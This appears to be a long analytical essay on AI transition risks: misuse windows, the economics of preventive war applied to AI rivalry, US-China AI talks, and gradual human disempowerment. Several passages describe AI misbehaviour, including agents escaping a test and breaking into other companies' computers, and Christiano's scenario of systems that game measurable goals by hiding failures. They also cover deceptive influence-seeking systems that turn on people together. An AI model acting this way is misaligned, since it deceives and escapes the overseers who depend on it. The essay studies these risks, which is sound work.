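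Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the AI group, 69 percent grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, though this difference could be due to chance. People with AI also got further in their tasks, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected far more, predicting that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group would complete the central tasks.

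Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Much laboratory skill is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions. The participants also struggled to get good answers from the models, which often made mistakes on the more technical tasks.

The trial tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and several OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. Developers have since replaced all of these with much stronger models, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of the newer ones. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. However, their participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would.

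Anyone can probably now get roughly the help those models gave. By April 2026 the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, slightly above GPT-5's 150.0. The index measures general ability rather than biology, so this assumes that general ability is a fair guide to how much a model helps with biology. The trial found the help from those models to be modest, so the worry is about the capabilities that spread next.

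### A vulnerable world or time to adapt

Bostrom gave the pessimistic view its best-known form in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. In one of his examples, anybody can build a nuclear weapon at home. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventing their misuse. At present, governments cannot reliably stop every individual from doing something terrible, and they often fail to cooperate with one another. Among billions of people, a few will always want to cause mass destruction.

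In terms of the exposure window, a black ball is a capability with an infinite D, because no defense against it ever becomes adequate. A longer lag then only delays the start of the danger, so some people want governments to indefinitely keep dangerous AI away from everyone who might misuse it.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner agrees with pessimists that AI may make catastrophic attacks much easier, that people will attempt them and that even one success could be catastrophic. But she thinks indefinite restrictions would become more invasive and less effective, because the cost of any fixed capability keeps falling. She compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until the authorities have to watch anybody with a large enough plot of land. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute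 points out that nuclear controls have been enormously costly even though bombs depend on enriched uranium, which is a physical bottleneck.

Toner proposes treating the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. They might stockpile protective equipment, screen orders for synthetic DNA, build better systems for detecting outbreaks, or help power companies and hospitals improve their security. Much of this does not require advanced AI. She supports modest delays in open release to lengthen the buffer, and better forecasts to start it sooner. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens. The laboratory trial suggests that her warning was early, at least for that summer's models, which would leave more time to prepare.

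Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had made a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected when a given capability has spread to a given degree, and they think controlling who gets AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Their framework covers measures that avoid harmful uses, defend against them or remedy the damage. If attackers planned a cyberattack on a hospital, for example, the police might arrest them before they act, the hospital might repair its software, and good backups would let it recover afterward.

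These views conflict less than they seem to. Bostrom's hypothesis is about whether some capability has no adequate defense, and Toner does not claim that adaptation will always work. She writes that if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, "I don't particularly like our chances." She also warns that someone may find a way to make already widespread models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She is less hopeful that adaptation can protect people from AI systems that escape human control, because nobody has experience with machines smarter than people.

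Developers can deliberately lengthen the buffer, but so far they have done so only slightly. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores on hacking tests, then withheld the weights for two weeks while security partners evaluated the model. In the example above, a two-week delay would reduce an eight-month window to about seven and a half months.

### Whether more advanced AI would close the window sooner

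The argument for speed in Section 3 depends on advanced AI supplying the missing defenses. Bostrom, for example, thinks aligned superintelligence could counter new bioweapons.

Some evidence already suggests that better AI helps defenders. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser within two weeks. Anthropic reported that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, classed 14 as high-severity and sent the fixes to hundreds of millions of users. Mozilla then got access to Mythos Preview. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months. Mozilla used the adaptation buffer much as Toner recommends.

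But a fix protects people only after they install it, and in the meantime it can show attackers where the flaw is. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Anthropic found that its own models could also turn fixes into attacks, including its public models with the safeguards off. Firefox can update itself, but a hospital or a water company may depend on old equipment that it can't easily replace or switch off for repairs. The blogger jyn argues that deploying the fixes is now the hard part.

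Suppose defenders need 2 months to find flaws and write fixes, and another 10 to get the fixes installed. AI that does the first part ten times as fast reduces the total only from 12 months to 10.2. If followers catch up in four months, the window between their catching up and the fixes being installed shrinks from eight months to 6.2. But if the same progress also lets followers catch up in two months, the window is 8.2 months, slightly longer than before.

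A faster transition also puts more threats into the same period. Suppose a transition produces 12 dangerous capabilities, evenly spaced, each with the eight-month window of the original example. If it takes 12 years, no more than one window is open at a time, and the windows add up to 96 months. If it takes one year, as many as eight are open at once. If superintelligence closes every window on the day the year ends, the total falls to 36 months, which is the benefit advocates of speed hope for. But if its defenses take another six months to deploy, the total is 81 months, only a little better than the slow transition, and defenders have to deal with most of it at once.

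The case for speed is much stronger if one of the capabilities is close to a black ball, with no good defense short of superintelligence. Biology is the usual candidate, since Pilz and his coauthors think it may greatly favor attackers. If such a capability becomes widespread six months into the transition, people are exposed to it for 18 months in a two-year transition and nine and a half years in a ten-year one. But a faster transition only helps if the superintelligence is aligned and can stop a pathogen in a world where vaccines still have to be manufactured and people still have to agree to take them.

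## Whether a long period of rival powers makes war more likely

Critics argue that a gradual AI transition creates more chances for war because several powers would spend more years with advanced AI and no settlement between them. A government might attack to stop a rival from pulling ahead, misjudge its opponent's strength, or start a war by accident. The best-known theory of why states fight supports only part of this objection. It implies that slow changes in the balance of power are safer than sudden ones, so a gradual transition should make some wars less likely. But a gradual transition may still include sudden shifts, and the risk of accidental war adds up for as long as the rivalry lasts.

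### Why a rising power's promises are hard to trust

Wars are hard to explain if governments are rational. Fighting destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would usually do better to agree on roughly the division that a war would produce instead of fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives two main reasons they may fail to agree. They may hide or exaggerate their strength, so that they can't agree on who would win. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which both would prefer some deal to war but neither can trust the other to keep it.

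A commitment problem can arise when one state is gaining strength. The rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future power, and the declining state would like to believe it. As Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both know the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant. No court or police force can hold a state to its word. The declining state may therefore fight now, while it still has a good chance of winning.

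In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion. Before the First World War, for example, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Even without attacking Germany, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans and endangered Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. German leaders would not have believed a Russian promise of restraint.

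The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious. German leaders seem to have hoped in July 1914 that Russia would back down, so the fear of decline probably made them more willing to risk war without being enough to cause one.

### Sudden and gradual shifts in power

A simple version of Fearon's model shows why speed matters. Two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period. Each values next period's prize at 0.9 times this period's (the discount factor), so the whole series of prizes is worth 10. Each state loses 1 by going to war, and the winner keeps every prize from then on. A state with a chance p of winning therefore expects 10p − 1 from fighting.

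If the declining state gives way instead, the most it can get this period is the whole prize. Next period its chance of winning will have fallen to p′, and the rising state will leave it just enough to make fighting not worthwhile, which is 10p′ − 1. The declining state therefore fights now if

10p − 1 > 1 + 0.9 × (10p′ − 1).

Suppose the declining state's chance of winning is about to fall from 0.7 to 0.4. Fighting is worth 6 to it, and giving way is worth at most 3.7, even if the rising state offers it the entire prize this period, so it fights. If its chance is about to fall only to 0.67, giving way can be worth 6.13, which is more than fighting, so there is no war. The table shows what happens when the fall from 0.7 to 0.4 takes different lengths of time.

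| Periods the fall takes | Fall per period | Value of fighting at the start | Most it can get by giving way | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 6 | 3.70 | War |
| 3 | 0.10 | 6 | 5.50 | War |
| 6 | 0.05 | 6 | 5.95 | War |
| 7 | 0.043 | 6 | 6.01 | Peace |
| 10 | 0.03 | 6 | 6.13 | Peace |

The declining state ends up equally weak in every peaceful case. A slow decline helps because the rising state can compensate the declining state a little at a time, so the declining state never has to rely on a promise about the distant future. But if the declining state's chance of winning starts above 0.83, even a fall of 0.03 per period brings war, because a state that is almost sure to win has more to gain from fighting at once.

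Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) finds the same mechanism behind several apparently different causes of war. In his general condition, bargaining fails when power shifts by more in one period than the two states together save by not fighting. His version of the preventive-war model lets the declining state propose the later terms, so it keeps the gains from peace. With the numbers above, its chance of winning would have to fall by more than about 0.24 in one period to cause a war, compared with about 0.044 in Fearon's version. A fall from 0.7 to 0.5 therefore leads to war if the rising state sets the later terms, but not if the declining state does.

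Powell also measures a war's destruction as a share, d, of what the states are fighting over. If they care about the future almost as much as the present, a single shift in the odds causes war when it is larger than d/(1 − d). A war that would destroy a tenth of the prize becomes worthwhile when the shift exceeds 0.11. If it would destroy half, no shift is large enough. Nuclear powers should therefore tolerate very large shifts before they start an all-out war. But a cyberattack on a rival's data centers would destroy far less, and a government that expected it to stay limited might be tempted by a much smaller shift.

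On this theory, a gradual transition has an advantage over a takeoff that makes one country far more powerful than the rest within months. If a gradual transition preserves something like the existing balance of power, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected, governments will have fewer sudden losses to fear.

### Breakthroughs, accidents and the cost of weapons

Power can still shift suddenly in the middle of a slow transition. Several years of steady progress might end with one country close to superintelligence and the others expecting it to dominate them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that applies Fearon's theory to AI, puts the chance that a country which develops superintelligence alone will gain a decisive strategic advantage at more than 50 percent. With such an advantage, it could break any earlier treaty and nobody could punish it. (Section 4 covered the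 dispute over whether a slow takeoff allows a decisive lead at all.)

In the worked example, a state that expects to have no chance after its rival's breakthrough can get at most one more prize, worth 1, by giving way. It will fight if 10p − 1 is more than 1, where p is its chance of winning, so even a 21 percent chance is enough.

A state may attack even if it thinks a rival's breakthrough is unlikely. Suppose two states are evenly matched, and one fears that the other will make a decisive breakthrough next period. Fighting is worth 4 to the fearful state, and it will attack if it puts the chance of a breakthrough above one in six. If its chance of winning a war today is 0.7 instead, it will attack when it puts that chance above about 7 percent. The stronger state attacks at a lower perceived risk because it has more to lose. A long transition also gives states more occasions when they might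 form such a fear, perhaps wrongly.

A longer transition also leaves more time for war to start by accident. A constant 1 percent yearly chance of accidental war adds up to 2 percent over two years and 9.6 percent over ten. Even if spreading the transition over ten years removed every risk of preventive war, it would be safer than a two-year transition only if the shorter one carried more than about a 7.7 percent chance of preventive war. Extra competitors could make accidents more likely, because five powers form ten pairs that might fight, while two powers form only one.

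The 1 percent is only an illustration. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, says there are still no concrete scenarios of how AI errors might start, escalate or prolong a war. Without such scenarios, nobody can say how much AI adds to the risk that nuclear powers already run. As in Section 3, any risk that would continue after the transition is not a risk of making the transition longer.

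Powell describes another cause of war that depends directly on how long a rivalry lasts. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a government may decide that one war to remove the threat would be cheaper than paying indefinitely. Suppose that two evenly matched states share the prize equally and each spends 0.2 per period on weapons, while a war would cost 1 and end the spending. If they expect a peaceful settlement after five periods, each expects to spend about 0.8 on weapons, with future spending discounted, so peace is cheaper. If they expect the rivalry to last ten periods, that figure rises to 1.3, and war looks cheaper.

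This mechanism is the objection's best theoretical support, because the length of the rivalry causes the war even though power never shifts. But it requires the losses from war to be fairly small. If they were 2 or more in this example, the two states would keep paying for weapons however long they expected the rivalry to last. For nuclear powers, the mechanism is a more plausible explanation of limited attacks than of all-out war.

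### Hidden strength and the advantage of striking first

Even without a shift in power, states may fight because they disagree about who would win. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Fearon points out that Japan knew much more than Russia about its own army and had better intelligence on Russian weaknesses. Japan might have won concessions by showing Russia what it knew, but doing so would have revealed its plans, and the Russians had no reason to believe claims without evidence.

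AI capabilities may be even harder to judge than armies. According to the forum post, satellite images can show how many tanks a country has and roughly how large its data centers are, but not which algorithms run in them. A government that has found a way into its rival's military networks can't prove it without helping the rival fix the vulnerability.

A longer transition gives spies and inspectors more time to correct such mistakes, but better information does not always make peace more likely. The post concedes that a country might become more willing to attack if it learned how far ahead its rival was. Openness helps states agree on who would win a war today, though it may also show one of them that it is about to fall behind.

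The advantage of striking first by surprise can also make peace harder to keep. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1, and whichever strikes first has a 60 percent chance of winning it. Each would lose 0.15 in a war, whoever won. Each will refrain from attacking if it gets at least 0.45, so they can share the prize. If the first to strike has a 70 percent chance, each needs at least 0.55, and no division gives both enough. AI could create such an advantage if, for example, it could disable an enemy's communications before the enemy could respond.

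Fearon doubts that the advantage of attacking first causes many wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 apparently believed strongly in this advantage, but they had lived at peace with the same military technology until that July. He thinks it mainly makes other disputes more dangerous, because it leaves fewer deals that both sides would keep. On this view, a long transition with weapons that favor surprise would make each crisis harder to settle, though it would not make war inevitable.

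### Attacks on AI projects

A government that fears a rival's breakthrough might try to destroy the project instead of fighting a full war. It could hack the data centers, sabotage their power supply or bomb them. According to the forum post, superintelligence in a rival's hands would be much less frightening if the rival could guarantee that it would share the benefits and leave other countries alone. Without such a guarantee, an attack could be in a country's interest even if both governments would much rather cooperate.

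*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes deterrence based on this reasoning. Each government has a good reason not to try to dominate the world with AI if it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

Fearon's model gives some support to the idea. A rising state can benefit from limiting its own strength, because doing so may avert an attack. In the worked example, a state whose chance of winning jumps from 0.3 to 0.6 in one period provokes a war and expects a payoff of 2. If it gains the same strength over ten periods, it avoids war and expects a payoff of 4. European states once had a similar practice called "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make gains too, so that they would have less reason to attack.

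Deterrence needs a line that everyone can recognize, and gradual progress has no such line. Each new model is only a little better than the last, so a government would struggle to justify an attack over any particular one. A rival that understood this could advance just slowly enough to avoid provoking anybody. That would keep the peace, but the rival could still eventually become dominant, which the threat of attack was supposed to prevent. Two governments might also draw the line in different places, and one might cross the other's without knowing.

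Secrecy makes war more likely. A government that cannot see what AI systems its rival is training may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. It could demand inspections, but the inspectors might learn how to copy the project or where to strike it.

Even a successful strike might only delay the rival. Leventoğlu and Slantchev's *The Armed Peace* (2007) criticizes the usual account of preventive war for not explaining how fighting solves the commitment problem. In the worked example, war solves it by assumption, since the winner keeps every later prize. A rival whose data center was bombed would still have its engineers and most of its knowledge. It could rebuild somewhere better protected, and the attacker would face the same choice again. If each attack independently had a 5 percent chance of escalating into a major war, the chance over ten attacks would be about 40 percent.

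Deterrence could therefore give governments more time, which would help if they used it to negotiate or make AI safer. But it would also prolong the armed rivalry that critics of a gradual transition worry about, and add occasional sabotage.

### Conflict between AI systems

Governments may eventually let AI systems handle some of the bargaining and fighting. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, treats conflict as one of the dangers when many AI systems interact. Fearon's argument applies to AI systems too, because two systems that cannot verify each other's strength or trust each other's promises could also fail to make a deal.

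AI might also make promises easier to trust. The forum post suggests building a superintelligence that would refuse to help its own country disempower others. It also suggests that much better lie detection could show whether leaders intend to keep the treaties they sign. The first idea addresses the commitment problem directly, though other countries would need a way to check that nobody had secretly retrained the system. Lie detection would help less, because a leader who intends to keep a treaty may later change his mind or lose office.

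Machines could make threats more believable too. Fearon notes that a declining state would have no need to attack now if it could commit itself to fight later rather than accept harsher terms. An AI ordered to fight unless the state received a certain share might supply that commitment, because it could not give way at the last moment as a human negotiator might. When the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.5, as in the earlier comparison, such a threat could prevent a war by forcing the rising state to leave it more. But if both states did this, and each set its AI's minimum share at 6 of the 10 available, they would fight even though neither government wanted to, because neither AI could back down.

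### The American and Chinese talks

The United States and China began a new round of talks on some of these dangers in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" on AI during trade negotiations that month. A few days later, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

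The official statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue that would meet again "by November", and China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" that would meet again "in November". In a speech on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the American aims were to prevent misunderstandings and to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

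An incident channel could be useful if, for example, an American company's agents escaped during a test and broke into Chinese computers, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A quick explanation might stop China from treating the accident as an attack. But a government that had attacked deliberately would also call it an accident. Fearon shows that when a speaker gives up nothing by making a statement and has a reason to lie, the statement may not reduce the risk of war at all. The channel will work best if the two sides can back up their messages with evidence, such as records of what the agents did.

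Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement is broader than one from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi said that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

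The new understanding is also vague. VOA reports that it does not appear in any written statement from the talks. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's account calls for AI to remain under human control but mentions no specific limits on military systems. The article also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by late November neither government had explained how human oversight would work in practice.

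If both countries keep to the understanding, it should make a software error less likely to start a war. It may do less to stop commanders from accepting whatever a machine recommends. Liao warns that they could come to rely on such recommendations under the pressure of war, and he says China's army wants AI partly to act faster than its enemies. The understanding also does nothing about preventive war, because leaders can decide to attack a rising rival after careful human deliberation.

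The United States is trying to keep its lead. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers can rent in foreign data centers. China threatened countermeasures. Bessent said that competition would not affect the agreement on military AI, and that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

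Selling chips to China raises another form of the commitment problem, because each concession makes the buyer stronger. Fearon's example is Finland, which refused in 1939 to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more. The Soviet Union then invaded. Powell explains that such concessions need not cause war if each one changes the balance of power only slightly, but war becomes likely when the next one would change it greatly. Gradual chip sales might therefore be fairly safe, unless some amount of computing power would let China build a decisive system. Neither government knows whether such an amount exists, or how close China is to it.

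The dialogue has not yet produced a way for either country to bind itself. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session in November, though The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that in Shenzhen both leaders promised more cooperation on AI. Trump told Xi at that meeting that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump has two years left in office, and a gradual transition could easily last longer.

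## How delegation in small steps could end human control

The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen would keep people involved in military decisions. Nothing similar covers the far larger number of decisions that companies, courts, schools and tax offices make every day. AI could take these over one at a time because it handles them better or more cheaply. Some critics fear that people would lose all control over their societies, even if no AI system ever rebelled or suddenly became much more capable.

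Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest version of this argument. By disempowerment they mean that people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. They make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way through deliberate acts such as voting and buying, and also because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
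3. If AI does the work and the thinking instead, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. These systems already reward some behavior that harms people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a fault in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people become disempowered, perhaps so completely that they can no longer feed or protect themselves.

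Kulveit and his coauthors think this loss of human control would be permanent. It could even end in extinction, because keeping people alive and well takes a lot of resources that AI-run institutions might use for something else.

### Explicit and implicit influence

People influence an institution explicitly when they act to change what it does, for example by voting, going on strike or boycotting a company. Implicit influence comes from the institution's need for people. A company that needs workers has to pay them, and an army that needs recruits has to feed them, whether or not anybody campaigns for it. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit influence matters more. It is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

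Suppose a government needs the help of 500 officials to do something plainly illegal, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of refusing or telling a newspaper. The chance that at least one does so is over 99 percent. If AI does most of the work and only 20 officials need to know, the chance falls to 18 percent, even though the constitution and the voters are the same.

Explicit influence often depends on implicit influence. A strike hurts only employers who need the strikers. A boycott requires customers with money to spend elsewhere, and most people get their money from work. Even an election changes policy only if officials carry out the winner's instructions.

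### The economy, culture and the state

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income goes to labor. The people who spend and the people who earn wages are mostly the same. Somebody can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas worked for wages, and because the buyer earned wages too. If AI did most of the work, this loop would break, because businesses would have less need to pay people, and people would have less money to influence what businesses produce.

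Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to others. AI may be able to do those too. It is also cheap to copy, and using it requires no minimum wage or social security contributions. Kulveit and colleagues add that people will stop preparing for jobs they expect to disappear, and employers will stop training them. The resulting shortage of skilled people gives employers another reason to use AI.

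Workers who judge the transition by their pay may see no reason to object until quite late. In a simplified model that Kulveit and his coauthors present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, because the work that still needs people becomes more valuable. Wages then collapse before AI has taken over every task, because too many people are competing for the work that remains.

Culture, including beliefs, customs and art, has also depended on people to pass it on. Harmful ideas can spread, but a movement that ruins its members eventually runs short of people to spread it. That limit would weaken if AI systems could write, recommend and pass on ideas among themselves. A small early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about Sydney, their writing became training data, and a few lines of prompting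 could later make other companies' models behave like it. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI could easily reproduce it, and ideas that are bad for people could spread for the same reason.

Many people will welcome AI into their cultural lives, since it can offer patience and affection they do not get from anyone else. They will need time to learn its dangers, as they did with spam and social media, but AI may produce new kinds of manipulation faster than they can learn to recognize the earlier ones.

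Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given even autocrats reasons to treat them tolerably. A state that wants a productive workforce has to educate it. Kulveit and colleagues credit investment in education and the rule of law with helping South Korea and Taiwan become democracies after two generations. By contrast, the rulers of a "rentier state", which lives on oil or similar income, can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army with little taxation, so they have less reason to listen to the public. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. It might also not need human police and soldiers, whom the rulers of oil states still have to keep loyal.

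The connections between these systems can help correct problems, as when a government regulates an industry, but they can also do harm. Tobacco companies, for example, spent money for decades to influence both legislation and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people could do the same, and spend the profits on more lobbying.

Fixing one system can also shift the problem to another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everybody an income. People can buy things again, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. The government has more power over them and one less reason to care what they think. If it also regulates the media to protect people from AI propaganda, it gains some control over what voters believe. Giving voters more direct power over policy would help counter an unresponsive government, but it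 would leave policy more exposed to whatever shapes public opinion, which may be AI. Each remedy relies on another system continuing to serve people, and all these systems are under similar pressure to replace people with AI.

### Getting richer while losing influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people are well off but control a shrinking share of the world, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs.

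Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people consume 70 of them. AI then expands output to 1,000 units, of which people consume 140. They are twice as rich, and most people would experience the change as a boom. But this is relative disempowerment, because their share of output has fallen from 70 percent to 14 and most of the economy now produces things for AI-run companies.

It can become absolute if people have to compete with AI for things that are hard to make more of, such as land and energy. Suppose AI-run companies bid up prices until everything people need costs three times as much. The 140 units then buy what about 47 bought before, and people are a third poorer than when they started, though entertainment might still be almost free. Their earlier prosperity would not protect them, because they would already have lost the economic and political power to keep land and energy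 for themselves.

Some people would happily accept relative disempowerment. *Gradual disempowerment*, by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, acknowledges that a society run by benevolent AI for contented people might look like a utopia, and that humanity might one day choose it. The concern is that people could end up with something much worse without choosing it. Kulveit and colleagues consider even comfortable relative disempowerment an enormous loss if it lasts, because people could no longer direct the world's resources toward anything they cared about.

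### A tax authority that delegates one function at a time

Suppose a national tax authority has 20,000 employees and gives AI one more function every two years. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Year | Function given to AI | Staff left | What improves | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answering taxpayers' questions | 14,000 | Nobody has to wait | Clerks who hear about it when a rule is ruining people |
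| 3 | Choosing whom to audit | 13,000 | The authority finds more fraud | Officials who would notice a minister's critics on the list |
| 5 | Carrying out audits | 5,000 | Revenue rises and mistakes fall | Auditors who could refuse an order, and who might later have run the authority |
| 7 | Hearing appeals | 3,000 | Decisions take minutes | People who could overrule the system |
| 9 | Drafting tax rules | 2,500 | Loopholes close faster | People who understand the rules as a whole |

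Every step is an improvement, and an honest review would approve each one. The remaining employees supervise the system, which mostly means approving its recommendations. In year 11, a new finance minister suspects that the rules are unfair to small businesses. The minister's officials ask the system to investigate because no person is able to. The minister still has the legal power to order different rules, but no independent way to find out what effects they would have.

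Suppose instead that the head of the authority had stopped after year 3 and kept the human auditors. Large companies now use AI to plan their taxes, and the auditors cannot keep up, so revenue falls. A neighboring country that has automated its audits collects more, cuts its tax rates and attracts some of those companies. The finance ministry notices the lost revenue within a year, but the benefit of keeping human auditors appears only on the rare occasion when somebody gives an order they ought to refuse. A head who defended them would have little evidence of that benefit and would probably lose the job to somebody who promised to catch up with the neighbor.

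80,000 Hours describes the same pressure on companies. The first firms to hand decisions to AI do well and don't feel disempowered, so their competitors copy them. If a board later tries to overrule its AI, the share price may plummet because the AI's strategy was better.

The AI in this example never disobeys, and the people who run the tax authority get what they asked for at every stage. But 17,500 people who might have objected to a bad order no longer work there, and no one decided that taxpayers could do without that protection.

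### Why tests of each new model would miss the change

Suppose the authority adopts a new model at each step, and the developer tests each one before release. Every model may be accurate, honest and secure, and deserve to pass. The tests still would not detect the loss of control, because they measure what a model can do or tends to do, while control is lost through changes in who does the work and who can refuse to do it.

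Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats gradual loss of control as a separate risk from sudden loss of control. The leading companies' capability assessments usually cover sudden loss, hacking and weapons of mass destruction, but not gradual loss. The White House accord has a similar gap, since it asks companies to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models. A company could pass an audit of every promise in the accord while its customers were replacing their last human managers with AI.

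If one model is good enough for all five functions, the authority can hand them all over without any change in the technology, so there may be no new model to test. Good test results may also speed up the handover, since people delegate more readily to systems they have reason to trust.

Measuring human influence directly would work better, but only if somebody keeps track of the total loss. Suppose a regulator could measure it and blocked any step that reduced it by more than 5 percent. Twenty steps that each removed 4 percent of the remaining influence would all be legal, and together they would leave people with 44 percent of what they started with. Fifty such steps would leave them with 13 percent.

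Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labor and capital, along with the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. They also suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand the law. A developer cannot measure any of these by testing its own models in a laboratory.

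### Whether the AI has to be misaligned

Other writers have described similar losses of control, and they differ over how much the AI itself must be at fault. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, puts much of the blame on the AI. The essay describes what he thinks would happen if people failed to solve "intent alignment", the problem of building AI that tries to do what its users want.

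In the essay's first half, the trouble is that AI is best at goals that are easy to measure. It is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than the number of crimes, and easier to persuade voters than to help them work out what is true. At first, pursuing the measurable goal also serves the real one. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints may do so by improving its service. As the AI gets better at the task, it may find that it can also reduce complaints by hiding failures and intimidating people who complain. People will notice some of these problems and fix them. But eventually the fixes become too complicated for people to devise, so they use AI to devise them, and judge that work by easily measured results too. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everybody agrees that things have gone wrong, because for a while people really will be getting richer.

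The second half adds AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Like the deceptive systems discussed in Section 2, they behave well until they no longer need to, and meanwhile they make themselves useful and spread through the economy. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack strains society, many of the systems stop cooperating at about the same time, and people cannot recover. If people have been good at catching small failures, they may not get a medium-sized one to warn them. Christiano also describes a quieter ending, in which military leaders one day find that their orders have no effect.

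In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) puts most of the blame on competition. In his main story, software that helps managers turns out to be able to replace them, and companies that use it outperform those that don't. The automated companies trade mostly with one another because doing so is faster, and they come to form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. They sell people cheap and plentiful goods, so no court finds that they have harmed consumers. By the time people understand that the companies are not working for human survival, people are too dependent on the companies to stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as drinking water and oxygen.

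Critch then changes the details, but every version ends the same way. In one, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with strict rules lose business to countries with lax ones until the strict countries relax their rules. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends toward the same result whoever carries out each step. He gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up, and it may be easier to change the whole group's plans than to keep one member away. Similarly, shutting down one company in the production web would only leave room for another, so Critch recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as improving the AI.

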